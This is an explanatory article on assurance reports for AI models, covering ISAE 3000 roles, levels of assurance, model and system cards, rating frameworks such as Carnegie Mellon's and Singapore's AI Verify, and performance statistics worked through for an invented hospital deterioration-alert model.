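# Assurance reports on AI models: what they contain, how the evidence is produced, and how they are used

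## What an assurance report is and who relies on it

An assurance report on an AI model is a document in which an assessor (the person or body that examines the model and signs the conclusion) tells others how far they can trust stated claims about it. It covers how well the model performs, how it fails, how much risk remains after safeguards and how confident the assessor is. Its readers must rely on the model but cannot inspect it, such as a hospital that buys it, a bank that lends based on its scores, a regulator or a patient. The practice comes from accounting, where outside professionals give opinions on company accounts to investors who never see the ledgers.

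Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade association techUK (DSIT is the British technology ministry). Investors now ask for assurance evidence before they put money in, and insurers consider it when they decide on cover. Governments and affected communities may also rely on assurance. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, argues in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* that they need "justified trust" as much as buyers do, meaning trust that someone can show to be well founded.

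None of these people can see much of how a developer tests its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits for the developers of the most capable models, points out that public information rarely shows under what conditions a developer ran a test, whether the result carries over to real use, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. The developer knows these things but has a commercial interest in the results, and outsiders without that interest usually lack access. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), British assurance firms also complain that clients withhold information to protect commercial secrets or because they fear that sharing it would weaken their security.

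In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a model that uses the pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood tests of each patient on a ward to score, every hour, the chance that the patient will deteriorate (die or need intensive care) within a day. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse. The company trained the model on old records from other hospitals and advertises a high detection rate. A hospital wants to use it on all its general wards, but its clinical safety committee of doctors, nurses and managers has to approve it first. Nobody on the committee can examine the training records or tell whether the advertised rate would hold for the hospital's own patients.

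### Evaluation, documentation, audit and assurance

The company in the invented example would probably send the committee a folder with a test score and a product description. The score comes from an evaluation, in which someone ran the model on a set of cases and counted how often it was right. The description is documentation, the maker's account of what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what its limits are. Both may be accurate, but the committee has only the maker's word for that.

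Assurance is work that gives people other than a model's developer justified confidence in stated claims about the model. It does so by checking the claims against criteria, which are standards or thresholds fixed beforehand. An assurance report is the document this work produces. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) distinguishes assurance from testing. Testers work on the system itself, and an assurance practitioner then applies professional judgment to the evidence from the tests and gives an opinion that others can reasonably rely on.

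Writers differ on how auditing relates to assurance. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Their audits cover a company's governance and continue after release. On this definition, auditing is the way to get assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They describe an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find failures to comply. Assurance covers both the outcomes and the process behind them, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve the system, so an audit is one large part of assurance. The UK government likewise treats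 auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession.

Kim and colleagues take their distinction from business accounting, but accountants' own standards make a different one. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes those standards, including *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which governs assurance on almost anything other than company accounts. Under that standard, an audit is the kind of assurance engagement that deals with historical financial information. The distinction does not depend on whether the practitioner examines a process or an outcome, so assurance can cover both a statement about internal controls and one about greenhouse gas emissions.

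This disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it has one practical consequence, for how closely the assessor should work with the people who build the model. Kim and colleagues want assurance to involve continuous work with stakeholders to reduce risks. But an assessor who proposes a repair and later judges whether the repaired model is good enough is reviewing their own work, and the accountants' code of ethics lists self-review among the threats that a practitioner must guard against. ISAE 3000 still allows a practitioner to include recommendations in the report, as long as they are clearly separate from the conclusion.

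### The roles under ISAE 3000

An engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties: one that is responsible for the subject matter, one that examines it, and users who will act on the result. Someone must also measure the subject matter and someone must commission the work, and these may be the same people. The table shows these roles, and the other parts of an engagement, for the invented hospital model.

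| Element | Meaning under ISAE 3000 | Invented hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The software company |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures that thing against the criteria | The company's data scientists, who ran the tests |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner | The hospital |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and signs the conclusion | An outside testing firm (the assessor) |
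| Intended users | Make decisions with the help of the result | The safety committee, and perhaps the hospital's insurer |
| Subject matter | The thing that the measurer measures | The model's performance on general-ward patients |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for the measurement | A minimum share of deteriorating patients to catch, and a ceiling on false alarms |
| Evidence | What the practitioner uses to reach a conclusion | Patient records, model outputs, a fresh test run, interviews with engineers |
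| Conclusion | The practitioner's written opinion | Whether the company's statement about performance holds up against the criteria |

For a large general-purpose model, the developer would be the responsible party and usually also the measurer, and the users might include a regulator and thousands of businesses.

IAASB bars the practitioner from being the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The hospital's own analysts could run useful tests for the committee, but they could not act as the practitioner in an engagement their employer commissioned. The responsible party may also be the engaging party, so the software company could hire the assessor itself, subject to the separate rules on independence.

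An engagement can be either attestation or direct. In an attestation engagement, someone else does the measuring and the practitioner decides whether the result is free of material misstatement, including omissions. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. For the invented model, the practitioner would check the company's published detection rate in an attestation engagement, and calculate a new one from the hospital's records in a direct engagement.

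An assurance report depends heavily on its criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. For example, Brown says nobody can audit a claim that a system is fair, but an assessor can check whether selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance. If the criteria were designed for a particular purpose, the report must warn readers that the results may not suit another. An insurer or a second hospital reading the invented committee's report would need that warning, because the committee chose its limit on false alarms with its own nurses in mind.

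Brown, whose firm sells this kind of work, thinks ISAE 3000 can be used for AI models even though accountants wrote it. He cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires outside audits of very large online platforms and for which the European Commission took ISAE 3000 as its benchmark. By his account, the audit firms coped with the questions about procedure but found hardly any established criteria for the actual behaviour of the algorithms, so each firm had to construct its own from the text of the law. He also concedes that nobody has settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample when a model can answer the same question differently each time. The roles therefore seem to transfer to AI without much trouble, but most of the criteria do not exist yet.

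Another gap is that few people know both assurance and machine learning. A practitioner may bring in an outside expert but keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the standard's provisions on using experts, and the changes apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, and the wording of the conclusion shows which one applies. In the invented example, a reasonable assurance conclusion might read, "In our opinion, the model meets the committee's detection and false-alarm criteria in all material respects." A limited assurance conclusion would read, "On the basis of the work described here, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the model fails to meet those criteria." The first is a positive opinion based on fuller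 work. The second is a much weaker statement that restricted work found nothing wrong, and IAASB requires the practitioner to tell readers that the level of assurance is "substantially lower".

For limited assurance, a practitioner can rely on interviews and plausibility checks of the figures, and can examine fewer items. For the invented model, that might mean reading the company's test report, questioning its engineers and recalculating a few totals. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also need to obtain the hospital's records, run the model on data from patients not used to develop it, check how the company decided which patients counted as having deteriorated, and test the controls over that process where the conclusion depends on them.

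The IAASB treats the level of assurance, whether limited or reasonable, as a matter of judgment that practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify. Limited assurance ranges from a little more than trivial to just short of reasonable, so two limited assurance reports can rest on very different amounts of work. The reader has to check the summary of procedures to see how much was done. Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because the practitioner tests only a selection of items and most of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

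A practitioner may give separate conclusions on separate matters, such as reasonable assurance on the detection rate and limited assurance on data security. However, IAASB does not accept an assessor's inability to get evidence as grounds for changing a reasonable assurance engagement to a limited one, for example when the software company refuses halfway through to hand over its test records. Brundage and colleagues build on the accountants' two levels with four AI Assurance Levels, the second of which corresponds to reasonable assurance.

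### From datasheets to risk reports

The documents that AI developers publish about their models have a separate history. It begins in 2018, when several groups of researchers proposed standard forms for describing datasets and models. Gebru and colleagues suggested datasheets for datasets, which would record the data's origin, main characteristics, possible biases and suggested uses.

That August an IBM team, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), proposed a form for whole AI services in *FactSheets*. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, usually on the strength of its own tests. They recognised that a supplier who picks the metrics and test conditions can pick flattering ones, so they proposed standardising the tests precisely enough for customers to repeat them. This would avoid the burden of third-party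 testing, and they warned that compulsory outside checks might stifle a young industry. The approach works to the extent that customers can repeat the tests. The hospital in the invented example could do so if it had the staff and the records. Brundage and colleagues argue, in effect, that the approach cannot work for the most capable general-purpose models because too much of the relevant information is confidential, often for good reasons.

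Model cards followed in October 2018. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference the following January, proposed a record of one or two pages for every released model. Its nine sections run from basic details and intended use to test results, ethical considerations and caveats. The proposal was partly a response to failures discovered only after release. The researcher Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Model cards were therefore to break results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age together with sex. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for a broad readership, including software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions.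 They asked for the developer's name on the card partly so that readers could spot a conflict of interest.

As general-purpose models arrived, their developers began to publish longer documents called system cards. OpenAI used the name for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic used it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. These cards describe a system's properties and risks and often cite findings by outside testers. Brundage and colleagues remark that the distinction between model cards and system cards has blurred, because model cards often discuss parts of the surrounding system and system cards often discuss the model. In 2025 and 2026, developers including Anthropic added risk reports. In these periodic documents, a developer argues how much risk its models pose, given what they can do and what safeguards are in place.

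All of these are documentation, however long and candid they are, because the responsible party writes them. In the accountants' scheme, a system card is a set of claims that an assessor could test.

### Model and system

The model is the trained component of a system, which also includes software, safeguards, users and the setting. For example, Arnold and colleagues described a service that translates speech into speech in another language, which may chain together a model that recognises speech, one that translates and one that speaks. They added that a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe, and that people can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components.

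At the invented hospital, the model could be excellent, but patients could still deteriorate without anyone coming if the laboratory's blood results reach the model four hours late or the alerts go to a screen that nobody watches at night. A report on the model would not reveal either problem. The model could also miss a fair number of cases on a ward where nurses check every patient each hour anyway, and the system may still be safe enough. A good result for the system at this hospital does not show that it would be safe at another one with fewer nurses or a different threshold.

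Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of one part. They extend the point from the system to the company, since a developer can cause harm with a model that it uses only internally. Partnership on AI considers assurance most critical at the level of systems. It is also a mistake to draw a conclusion about a model from an examination of the company. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows that a company has proper procedures, but Brown notes that a company with excellent procedures can still deploy a biased hiring model.

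The hypothetical committee has to approve a system on its own wards, so it needs an assessor who looks at the alerts, the data feed and the staffing as well as the model. In this assessment, the hospital becomes a responsible party alongside the software company because it sets the threshold and decides how many nurses work at night.

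## What the report should contain

A reader of an assurance report needs to know which model the assessor examined, what they concluded and when that conclusion stops applying. No template is standard yet, and the published ones leave out different things. The table lists eleven parts that a reader such as the invented hospital's safety committee would need.

| Part | What the reader learns | What goes wrong without it |
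|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | The version, the configuration and which safeguards were on | The reader applies the results to a different version, or to one without its safeguards |
| Intended and excluded uses | The tasks, users and settings that the conclusion covers | Someone uses the model on patients or tasks that nobody tested |
| Scope and access | What the assessor examined, left out or could not see | The reader assumes that the assessor looked everywhere and found nothing |
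| Criteria | The thresholds, who fixed them and when | The developer can propose a threshold that the model has already passed |
| Evidence | The tests, records and interviews behind each finding | Nobody can check or repeat the work |
| Conclusion and level of confidence | The assessor's opinion, with limited or reasonable assurance | The reader has to interpret raw scores, or mistakes a light check for a thorough one |
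| Known limits | How the model tends to fail, and what the tests cannot show | Users discover failures that the assessor already knew about |
| Residual risk and its owner | The harm that remains after safeguards, and who answers for it | Everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with it |
| Validity conditions and expiry | The changes, or the date, that end the conclusion | People go on relying on the report after an update |
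| Recommendations | What to repair, and who should do it | The same faults turn up at the next assessment |
| What was withheld | Which findings are missing from this version, and who removed them | The reader mistakes an edited report for a full one |

The report should identify the model precisely, because a mistake there can make the rest of the report irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the system they tested matches the one in use, including its configuration and setting. In the invented example, the company might submit version 3.0 for testing but install version 3.1, or the hospital might raise the alert threshold after the assessment.

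The AI Assurance Lab at the University of Massachusetts's medical school tests AI tools for clinical learners and limits its findings to one version and one configuration. Its *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* lists changes that may call for a new assessment, such as a new model version, rewritten instructions, different safety controls or a different group of learners. The lab also warns that its 25 test scenarios do not represent every clinical condition, that it has not measured any effect on patients and that its report is not a certificate.

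Brundage and colleagues ask that the report's description of scope give the reason for every exclusion, such as a shortage of resources, a risk that does not apply or a refusal of access. Readers need the reason because an exclusion may well be a cause for concern if the developer refused access, but not if the risk does not apply. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

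It matters when the criteria were set, because people can easily adjust a standard once they know the results. If the invented model catches 72 per cent of deteriorating patients and nobody wrote down a threshold beforehand, the company can argue that 70 per cent was always a sensible target. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers record their questions, measures and conditions for success before seeing any results.

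Residual risk needs a named owner because the assessor cannot accept a risk on the hospital's behalf. If the model misses one deteriorating patient in five, someone at the hospital has to decide whether the nurses' ordinary rounds will catch those patients, and answer for that decision.

### What the developer can remove

Developers usually see a draft before anyone else. The AI Assurance Lab lets applicants correct facts about the system and the test conditions, but not change the criteria or the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also recommend recording the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

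Publication is harder to settle. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. In private, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared exposing their trade secrets. Another person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the details companies most want to keep secret include some that help outsiders assess how dangerous a model is. This can cause disputes and redactions.

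Some redaction is legitimate, and Brundage and colleagues plan for it with several versions of each report. The board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. That confirmation is valuable, but it would help readers if the auditor also listed the subjects of the missing passages and stated whether they affect the conclusion. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a deleted paragraph described the model's design or a dangerous failure.

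### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have published a method for producing a report, from the first interview to the final rating. It consists of a responsibility matrix, an interview protocol, a maturity matrix and a report template.

The responsibility matrix has a row for each of six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities that the system affects. Its columns are the stages of the system's life, from the first idea to monitoring after release. Each cell should show how much responsibility a group had at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the division of work differs between projects, so the assessor has to fill them in. A team earns the highest grade for involving stakeholders only if the stakeholders' actual involvement matched the matrix.

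The assessor then interviews people from each group. Everyone gets some general questions, such as what their responsibilities were and what they would change. Other questions depend on the group. The assessor asks leaders what would make them shut the system down, and asks end-users how they use its output to reach a decision. People affected by the system are asked how it could affect them and whether they have any way to give their views. The assessor also collects data, source code, models and documents.

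All this material goes into the maturity matrix, which divides the system's life into 41 subcategories. The assessor gives each subcategory one grade for the process the team followed and another for the outcome, for 82 grades in all, because a single grade would hide any difference between the two. The grades are Lagging (1), Basic (2), Intermediate (3) and Industry-Leading (4). For example, one subcategory covers what happens if the system causes harm. A team that has worked out its response to the most likely and most serious situations, including switching the model off, gets Intermediate for process. If the team has a procedure for returning to an earlier version but hasn't tried it or assigned the roles, it gets only Basic for outcome.

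The grades then determine a rating for each stage of the system's life:

| Rating | Meaning | When a stage receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate access to perform the evaluation | The assessor cannot grade some subcategory for lack of access |
| 2 | Adequate access, but below baseline expectations | At least one grade is Lagging |
| 3 | Meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice | The lowest grade is Basic |
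| 4 | Meets best practice | Every grade is Intermediate or higher |

The system's overall rating is the rating of its worst stage. If the assessor can assign all 82 grades and the lowest is *g*, the overall rating is therefore *g* + 1, up to a maximum of 4.

A rating for inadequate access is useful because it lets an assessor who has seen too little say so instead of guessing. But the rules have some odd effects. A system with one Lagging grade and 81 excellent ones gets the same overall rating as a system with 82 Lagging grades. Kim and colleagues also weight the subcategories equally, so a team with no accessible record of its decisions gets the same rating as a team with no means of switching off a harmful model. And a system can get the top rating, whose full wording includes "state-of-the-art industry standards", without any Industry-Leading grades.

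A rating of "inadequate access" also appears to override every other rating. A system with one stage rated 1 (inadequate access) and another rated 2 satisfies two of the written rules, and their order suggests that the 1 takes precedence. A developer that knows about a serious fault might therefore prefer to withhold a document and be rated "inadequate access", which sounds less damaging than "lack of compliance". The adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend would reduce that incentive.

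DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, the blank template on the website that hosts the framework, has sections for the purpose, scope, opinion, basis for the opinion and recommendations, and a chart of all the grades. The scope section has spaces for the date, the people interviewed and the materials reviewed. The recommendations come from the matrix, so the advice for a Lagging subcategory is to do whatever would make it Basic. The template has no separate space for the model's version, excluded uses, the owner of the residual risk, an expiry date or withheld findings. An assessor could easily add these, but the hospital committee should check that they are there.

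### What the pilots found

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had retired, and a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. Neither was in live use. They interviewed four people about the document tool and seven about the housing tool, for one to two hours each. None of the eleven came from the communities that the systems would affect.

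The interviews revealed problems that a test score would not show. The firm's leaders had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users properly and ended up, as its designer put it, "building something that no one was asking for". Users received the tool poorly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the public agency, an end-user could not find a way to get concrete information on what the housing model did for people. Staff turnover was a problem in both cases. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and one interviewee struggled to answer questions about work done long ago. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation with little money for assurance may get the most from it by doing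 it at the very start of a project.

They also showed the framework to six experts, three from financial services companies, two from a car manufacturer and one from a non-profit organisation. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Their doubts were more informative:

- One could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to outside assurance, since internal teams know the business and the system better.
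- One found the framework too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well.
- Several expected different assessors to reach different judgments, and one warned that errors could be "quite severe" when the system is risky.
- Some wanted changes for companies that build on somebody else's model, which is the usual situation for buyers of AI.

An end-user of the housing tool also thought that people in need of housing might not understand the interview questions at all.

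Kim and colleagues call this evidence exploratory, and it is thin. Members of the research team ran the pilots themselves, and they tested the matrix on the same document tool whose interviews they had used to design it. The experts judged the framework after a short presentation, without using it. The pilots also left out outcomes, because the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation. Applied strictly, the rules would probably have given both systems a rating of 1. A university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the work, and accounting firms would gain business if AI assurance became common. The pilots do show that structured interviews can find real problems. Finding out whether the ratings are accurate, or whether systems improve after an assessment, would take the kind of long randomised study that Kim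 and colleagues describe as the proper test.

### Two other formats

Brundage and colleagues propose a shorter list for audits of the most capable general-purpose models: the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning, the recommendations and, where confidentiality allows, detailed documentation. The conclusion is stated in words, for example that the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low, together with any reservations. The report gives the level of assurance separately, using their own four-step scale.

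That separation is an advantage over the Carnegie Mellon ratings, which put two matters on one scale. A rating of 1 describes how much the assessor could see, and the ratings from 2 to 4 describe how good the system is. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, a reader can learn that the auditor found low risk but had only modest access. They also want the unredacted report to give enough reasoning for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. But their list gives the assessor no rubric like the maturity matrix, and a conclusion in prose is harder to compare across companies than a number.

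Singapore's AI Verify, which two government agencies launched in 2022, uses a checklist. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample about a mock model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. It covers eleven principles, including transparency, safety and fairness, through three technical tests and 85 yes-or-no checks on the company's processes. A "yes" means the company has documents showing that it carried out the process. The mock company answered yes to 32 checks and no to 29, and marked 24 as not applicable. For most principles, a short text lists what the company has not done, explains what that means and recommends what to do next. These texts make the sample easier for a layperson to follow than a grid of grades.

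The AI Verify toolkit gives no overall grade. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the toolkit does not define ethical standards and so has "no pass or fail". In the sample's fairness test, for example, the company decides whether the measured difference between men and women is acceptable. Companies may assess themselves or bring in someone else. A checklist that a company completes about itself is documentation, and an outside assessor would have to verify the answers against thresholds fixed beforehand to turn it into assurance.

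The sample's summary page could also mislead a hurried reader. It shows "3 / 3" for tests successfully run, but this means only that the software finished running them. In the robustness test, which makes small changes to the input data, the model's accuracy fell from 50 to 26 per cent. The warning that the model may not be robust comes eight pages after the summary.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has since grown to 106 checks under the same eleven principles, ranging from 17 on safety to one on explainability. Since May 2025 it has also covered generative AI, for which a software tool can produce the summary report.

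### Does one overall grade help?

A committee comparing ten products would like a single grade for each. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) proposes a star rating for people such as purchasing managers, who have to choose a system but do not operate it. The rating is modelled on the padlock icon in a web browser, which reassures people who know nothing about encryption. Systems would earn stars for passing several independent kinds of assessment, and riskier uses would need more evidence.

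*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) gives this idea some support through interviews about labels for AI systems. One interviewee thought most people probably do not care about properly understanding an AI system, and another worried that technical measures might overwhelm end-users. But some doubted whether they could rely on a label, and one wanted a central authority so that companies could not invent their own labels. These individual opinions do not show that labels help people make better decisions.

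One objection to a single grade is that it can hide a failure on the quality that matters most. Many grades are weighted averages, in which the grader scores each quality from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that such an average can hide this kind of failure. Let *w* be the weight of the critical quality. System A scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − *w*. System B scores *b* on everything, so its average is *b*. Whenever *b* is above 0 but below 1 − *w*, system A gets the higher grade although it fails completely on the critical quality and system B does not.

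In the invented hospital example, the qualities might be detection, speed, security, documentation and ease of use, each with a weight of 0.2. A model that detects no deteriorating patients but is otherwise perfect would score 0.8, ahead of a model that scores 0.7 on everything. Increasing the weight on detection to 0.5 does not solve the problem, since the model that detects no one would still score 0.5 and beat one that scored 0.4 on everything. An average can help rank models that have already met the minimum on each critical quality, but it should not be used to decide whether they have met it.

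Someone also has to choose the weights. As *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety, security and privacy tests for language models, points out, a single ranking implicitly treats every dimension as equally important, although a healthcare system and a coding assistant have very different priorities. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) lets the user choose one of the weights. It combines a model's safety score *s* with a measure of its capability *c* in the formula

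score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

so that a more capable model scores lower as *w* increases. With invented values of 80 for safety and 60 for capability, the score is 80 when *w* is 0, about 57 when *w* is 0.5 and 40 when *w* is 1. The test results are the same each time.

A grader can avoid the problem with averages by using the worst result, as Kim and colleagues do, but then the grade doesn't distinguish one weakness from dozens. Some "worst-case" scores also contain an average. The one in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* takes a model's lowest score on each test item and then averages those minimums across a group of items, so good results on most items can still hide a few very bad ones.

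Other designs show the component scores. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system an overall grade and a grade for each type of hazard. The five grades run from Poor to Excellent and depend on the share of responses that break the benchmark's rules. The overall grade pools all the responses, so failures on a hazard with few test questions hardly affect it, but they still show in that hazard's own grade. Buyers need to know that "Good" means a violation rate between half and one and a half times that of a reference system, so a model can earn it by being about as safe as the reference, whether or not that is safe enough for a hospital. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, score five dimensions of trustworthiness, including transparency and usability, and suggest presenting the scores beside the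 system's performance.

The case against a single grade is stronger for approval decisions. The invented committee has one criterion for detection and another for false alarms, and the model has to meet both. A sentence such as "The model meets the detection criterion but not the false-alarm criterion" is nearly as short as a grade and far more useful. Grades may still help a buyer draw up a shortlist, if the buyer knows what they measure. The proposed stars reflect how much evidence exists, while an AILuminate grade reflects how the system behaved, and a buyer could easily confuse the two.

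### An outline for the hospital model

The report to the invented hospital's committee could fit this outline, in which every detail is fictional.

1. Model and system: version 3.1 of the deterioration model, connected to the hospital's live records. It alerts the ward nurse by phone when a patient's score passes 0.6. The assessor tested it from 1 to 26 March.
2. Uses: adults on general wards. The conclusion does not cover children, maternity patients or intensive care, or the use of scores to decide who can go home.
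3. Scope and access: the assessor ran the model on a year of the hospital's records, observed alerts on two wards and interviewed four engineers and nine nurses. The company refused access to its training records on grounds of confidentiality.
4. Criteria: the committee decided in January that the model must flag at least 80 per cent of patients who deteriorate within a day, with no more than four false alarms for each true one. Alerts must reach a nurse within five minutes.
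5. Evidence: the result for each criterion, with its margin of error and a breakdown by age, sex and ward. An annex describes the method in enough detail for another assessor to repeat it.
6. Conclusion: one sentence for each criterion, with reasonable assurance on detection and false alarms and limited assurance on the delivery of alerts.
7. Known limits: the model misses more patients when blood results arrive late. Without the training records, the assessor cannot tell which groups of patients the company left out when it built the model.
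8. Residual risk: some patients will deteriorate without an alert, and nurses will overlook some alerts. The medical director owns both risks, and nurses continue their ordinary rounds.
9. Validity: the conclusion lapses if the company installs a new version, or if the hospital changes the threshold or the laboratory feed. It expires after twelve months in any case.
10. Recommendations: the hospital's IT department should send any alert that goes unanswered for ten minutes to a second nurse, and should have this working before the launch.
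11. Withheld: the insurer's copy omits two paragraphs about the model's design, at the company's request. The assessor confirms that they do not affect the conclusion.

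## How performance is measured and reported

The main evidence in an assurance report is usually a set of counts. In the invented hospital example, suppose the assessor takes 2,000 patients from the hospital's records, picks one hour at random for each and looks up the model's score for that hour. Within a day of that hour, 200 patients deteriorated. The model had scored 164 of those 200 above the alert threshold of 0.6, along with 180 patients who did not deteriorate.

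| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 164 | 180 | 344 |
| No alarm | 36 | 1,620 | 1,656 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients that the model raises an alarm for, here 164 of 200, or 82 per cent. Machine-learning researchers usually call this "recall". Specificity is the share of the other patients that it raises no alarm for, 1,620 of 1,800, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 164 of 344, or 48 per cent.

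Overall accuracy is less useful. The model is right for 1,784 of the 2,000 patients, or 89 per cent, but a model that never raised an alarm would be right for 90 per cent.

Precision also depends on how common deterioration is. Suppose the hospital extends the model to quieter wards, where 2 per cent of patients deteriorate instead of 10 per cent, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 2,000 patients, 40 would deteriorate. The model would catch about 33 of them and raise 196 false alarms. Only one alarm in seven would be right, or six false alarms for each true one, which exceeds the committee's limit of four. A report that gives precision should therefore also give the share of positive cases in the test.

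### Intervals and subgroups

Another 2,000 patients would have given a slightly different sensitivity. A confidence interval shows how far chance of this kind could have moved the result. For a proportion, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For sensitivity, *n* is 200 rather than 2,000, because sensitivity is calculated only from the patients who deteriorated. With *p* = 0.82, the part in square brackets is 0.8296 ± 0.0541 and the divisor is 1.0192, so the interval runs from about 76 to 87 per cent.

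A simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable when groups are small or results are extreme. If a model caught 40 out of 40 patients, the formula would give an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, implying no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would run from 91 to 100 per cent.

The committee's criterion in the earlier outline, at least 80 per cent, does not specify whether the observed figure or the lower bound of the 95 per cent interval must reach it. The observed 82 per cent does, but the lower bound does not. Requiring a lower bound of at least 75 per cent would have been unambiguous, and the model would have met that criterion.

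The result for a subgroup may be much less certain. Suppose 40 of the deteriorating patients were under 50 and the model caught 28 of them, or 70 per cent. The interval runs from about 55 to 82 per cent. The true figure could be above or below 75 per cent, so the report should state that the evidence does not show that the model meets the criterion for this group, not that the model fails it. With only 40 cases, the model would have had to catch at least 36 to pass. The committee could ask for more records, or have nurses watch younger patients more closely in the meantime.

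The model identified 136 of the 160 older patients, or 85 per cent. The gap between the age groups is 15 points, with a margin of error of slightly more than 15 points, so chance could just about explain it. Misleading differences become more likely as the assessor compares more groups. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Assessors should therefore name the important subgroups before they see the results.

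### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A doctor can read a score of 0.6 as a 60 per cent chance that the patient will deteriorate only if the model is calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 20 per cent of patients with scores near 0.2 deteriorate, about 60 per cent of those with scores near 0.6 do, and so on. To check calibration, an assessor sorts patients into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share who deteriorated.

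The invented model is poorly calibrated. It raises an alarm only when a patient's score is above 0.6, so at least 60 per cent of alarms should be right, but only 48 per cent are. At least some of the high scores are therefore too high, which could mislead a doctor who uses the score itself to decide on treatment. Sensitivity and specificity are unaffected because they depend only on which patients score above the threshold. Good calibration is not enough on its own. A model that gave every patient a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated in this test but useless, because it would not distinguish between patients.

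Someone also has to choose the threshold. The table shows what the invented model might do at three settings.

| Threshold | Patients caught (of 200) | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 182 | 450 | 91% | 75% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 164 | 180 | 82% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 54 | 60% | 97% | 69% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 would catch 18 more patients and cause 270 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many alarms the nurses can answer, so the hospital should decide.

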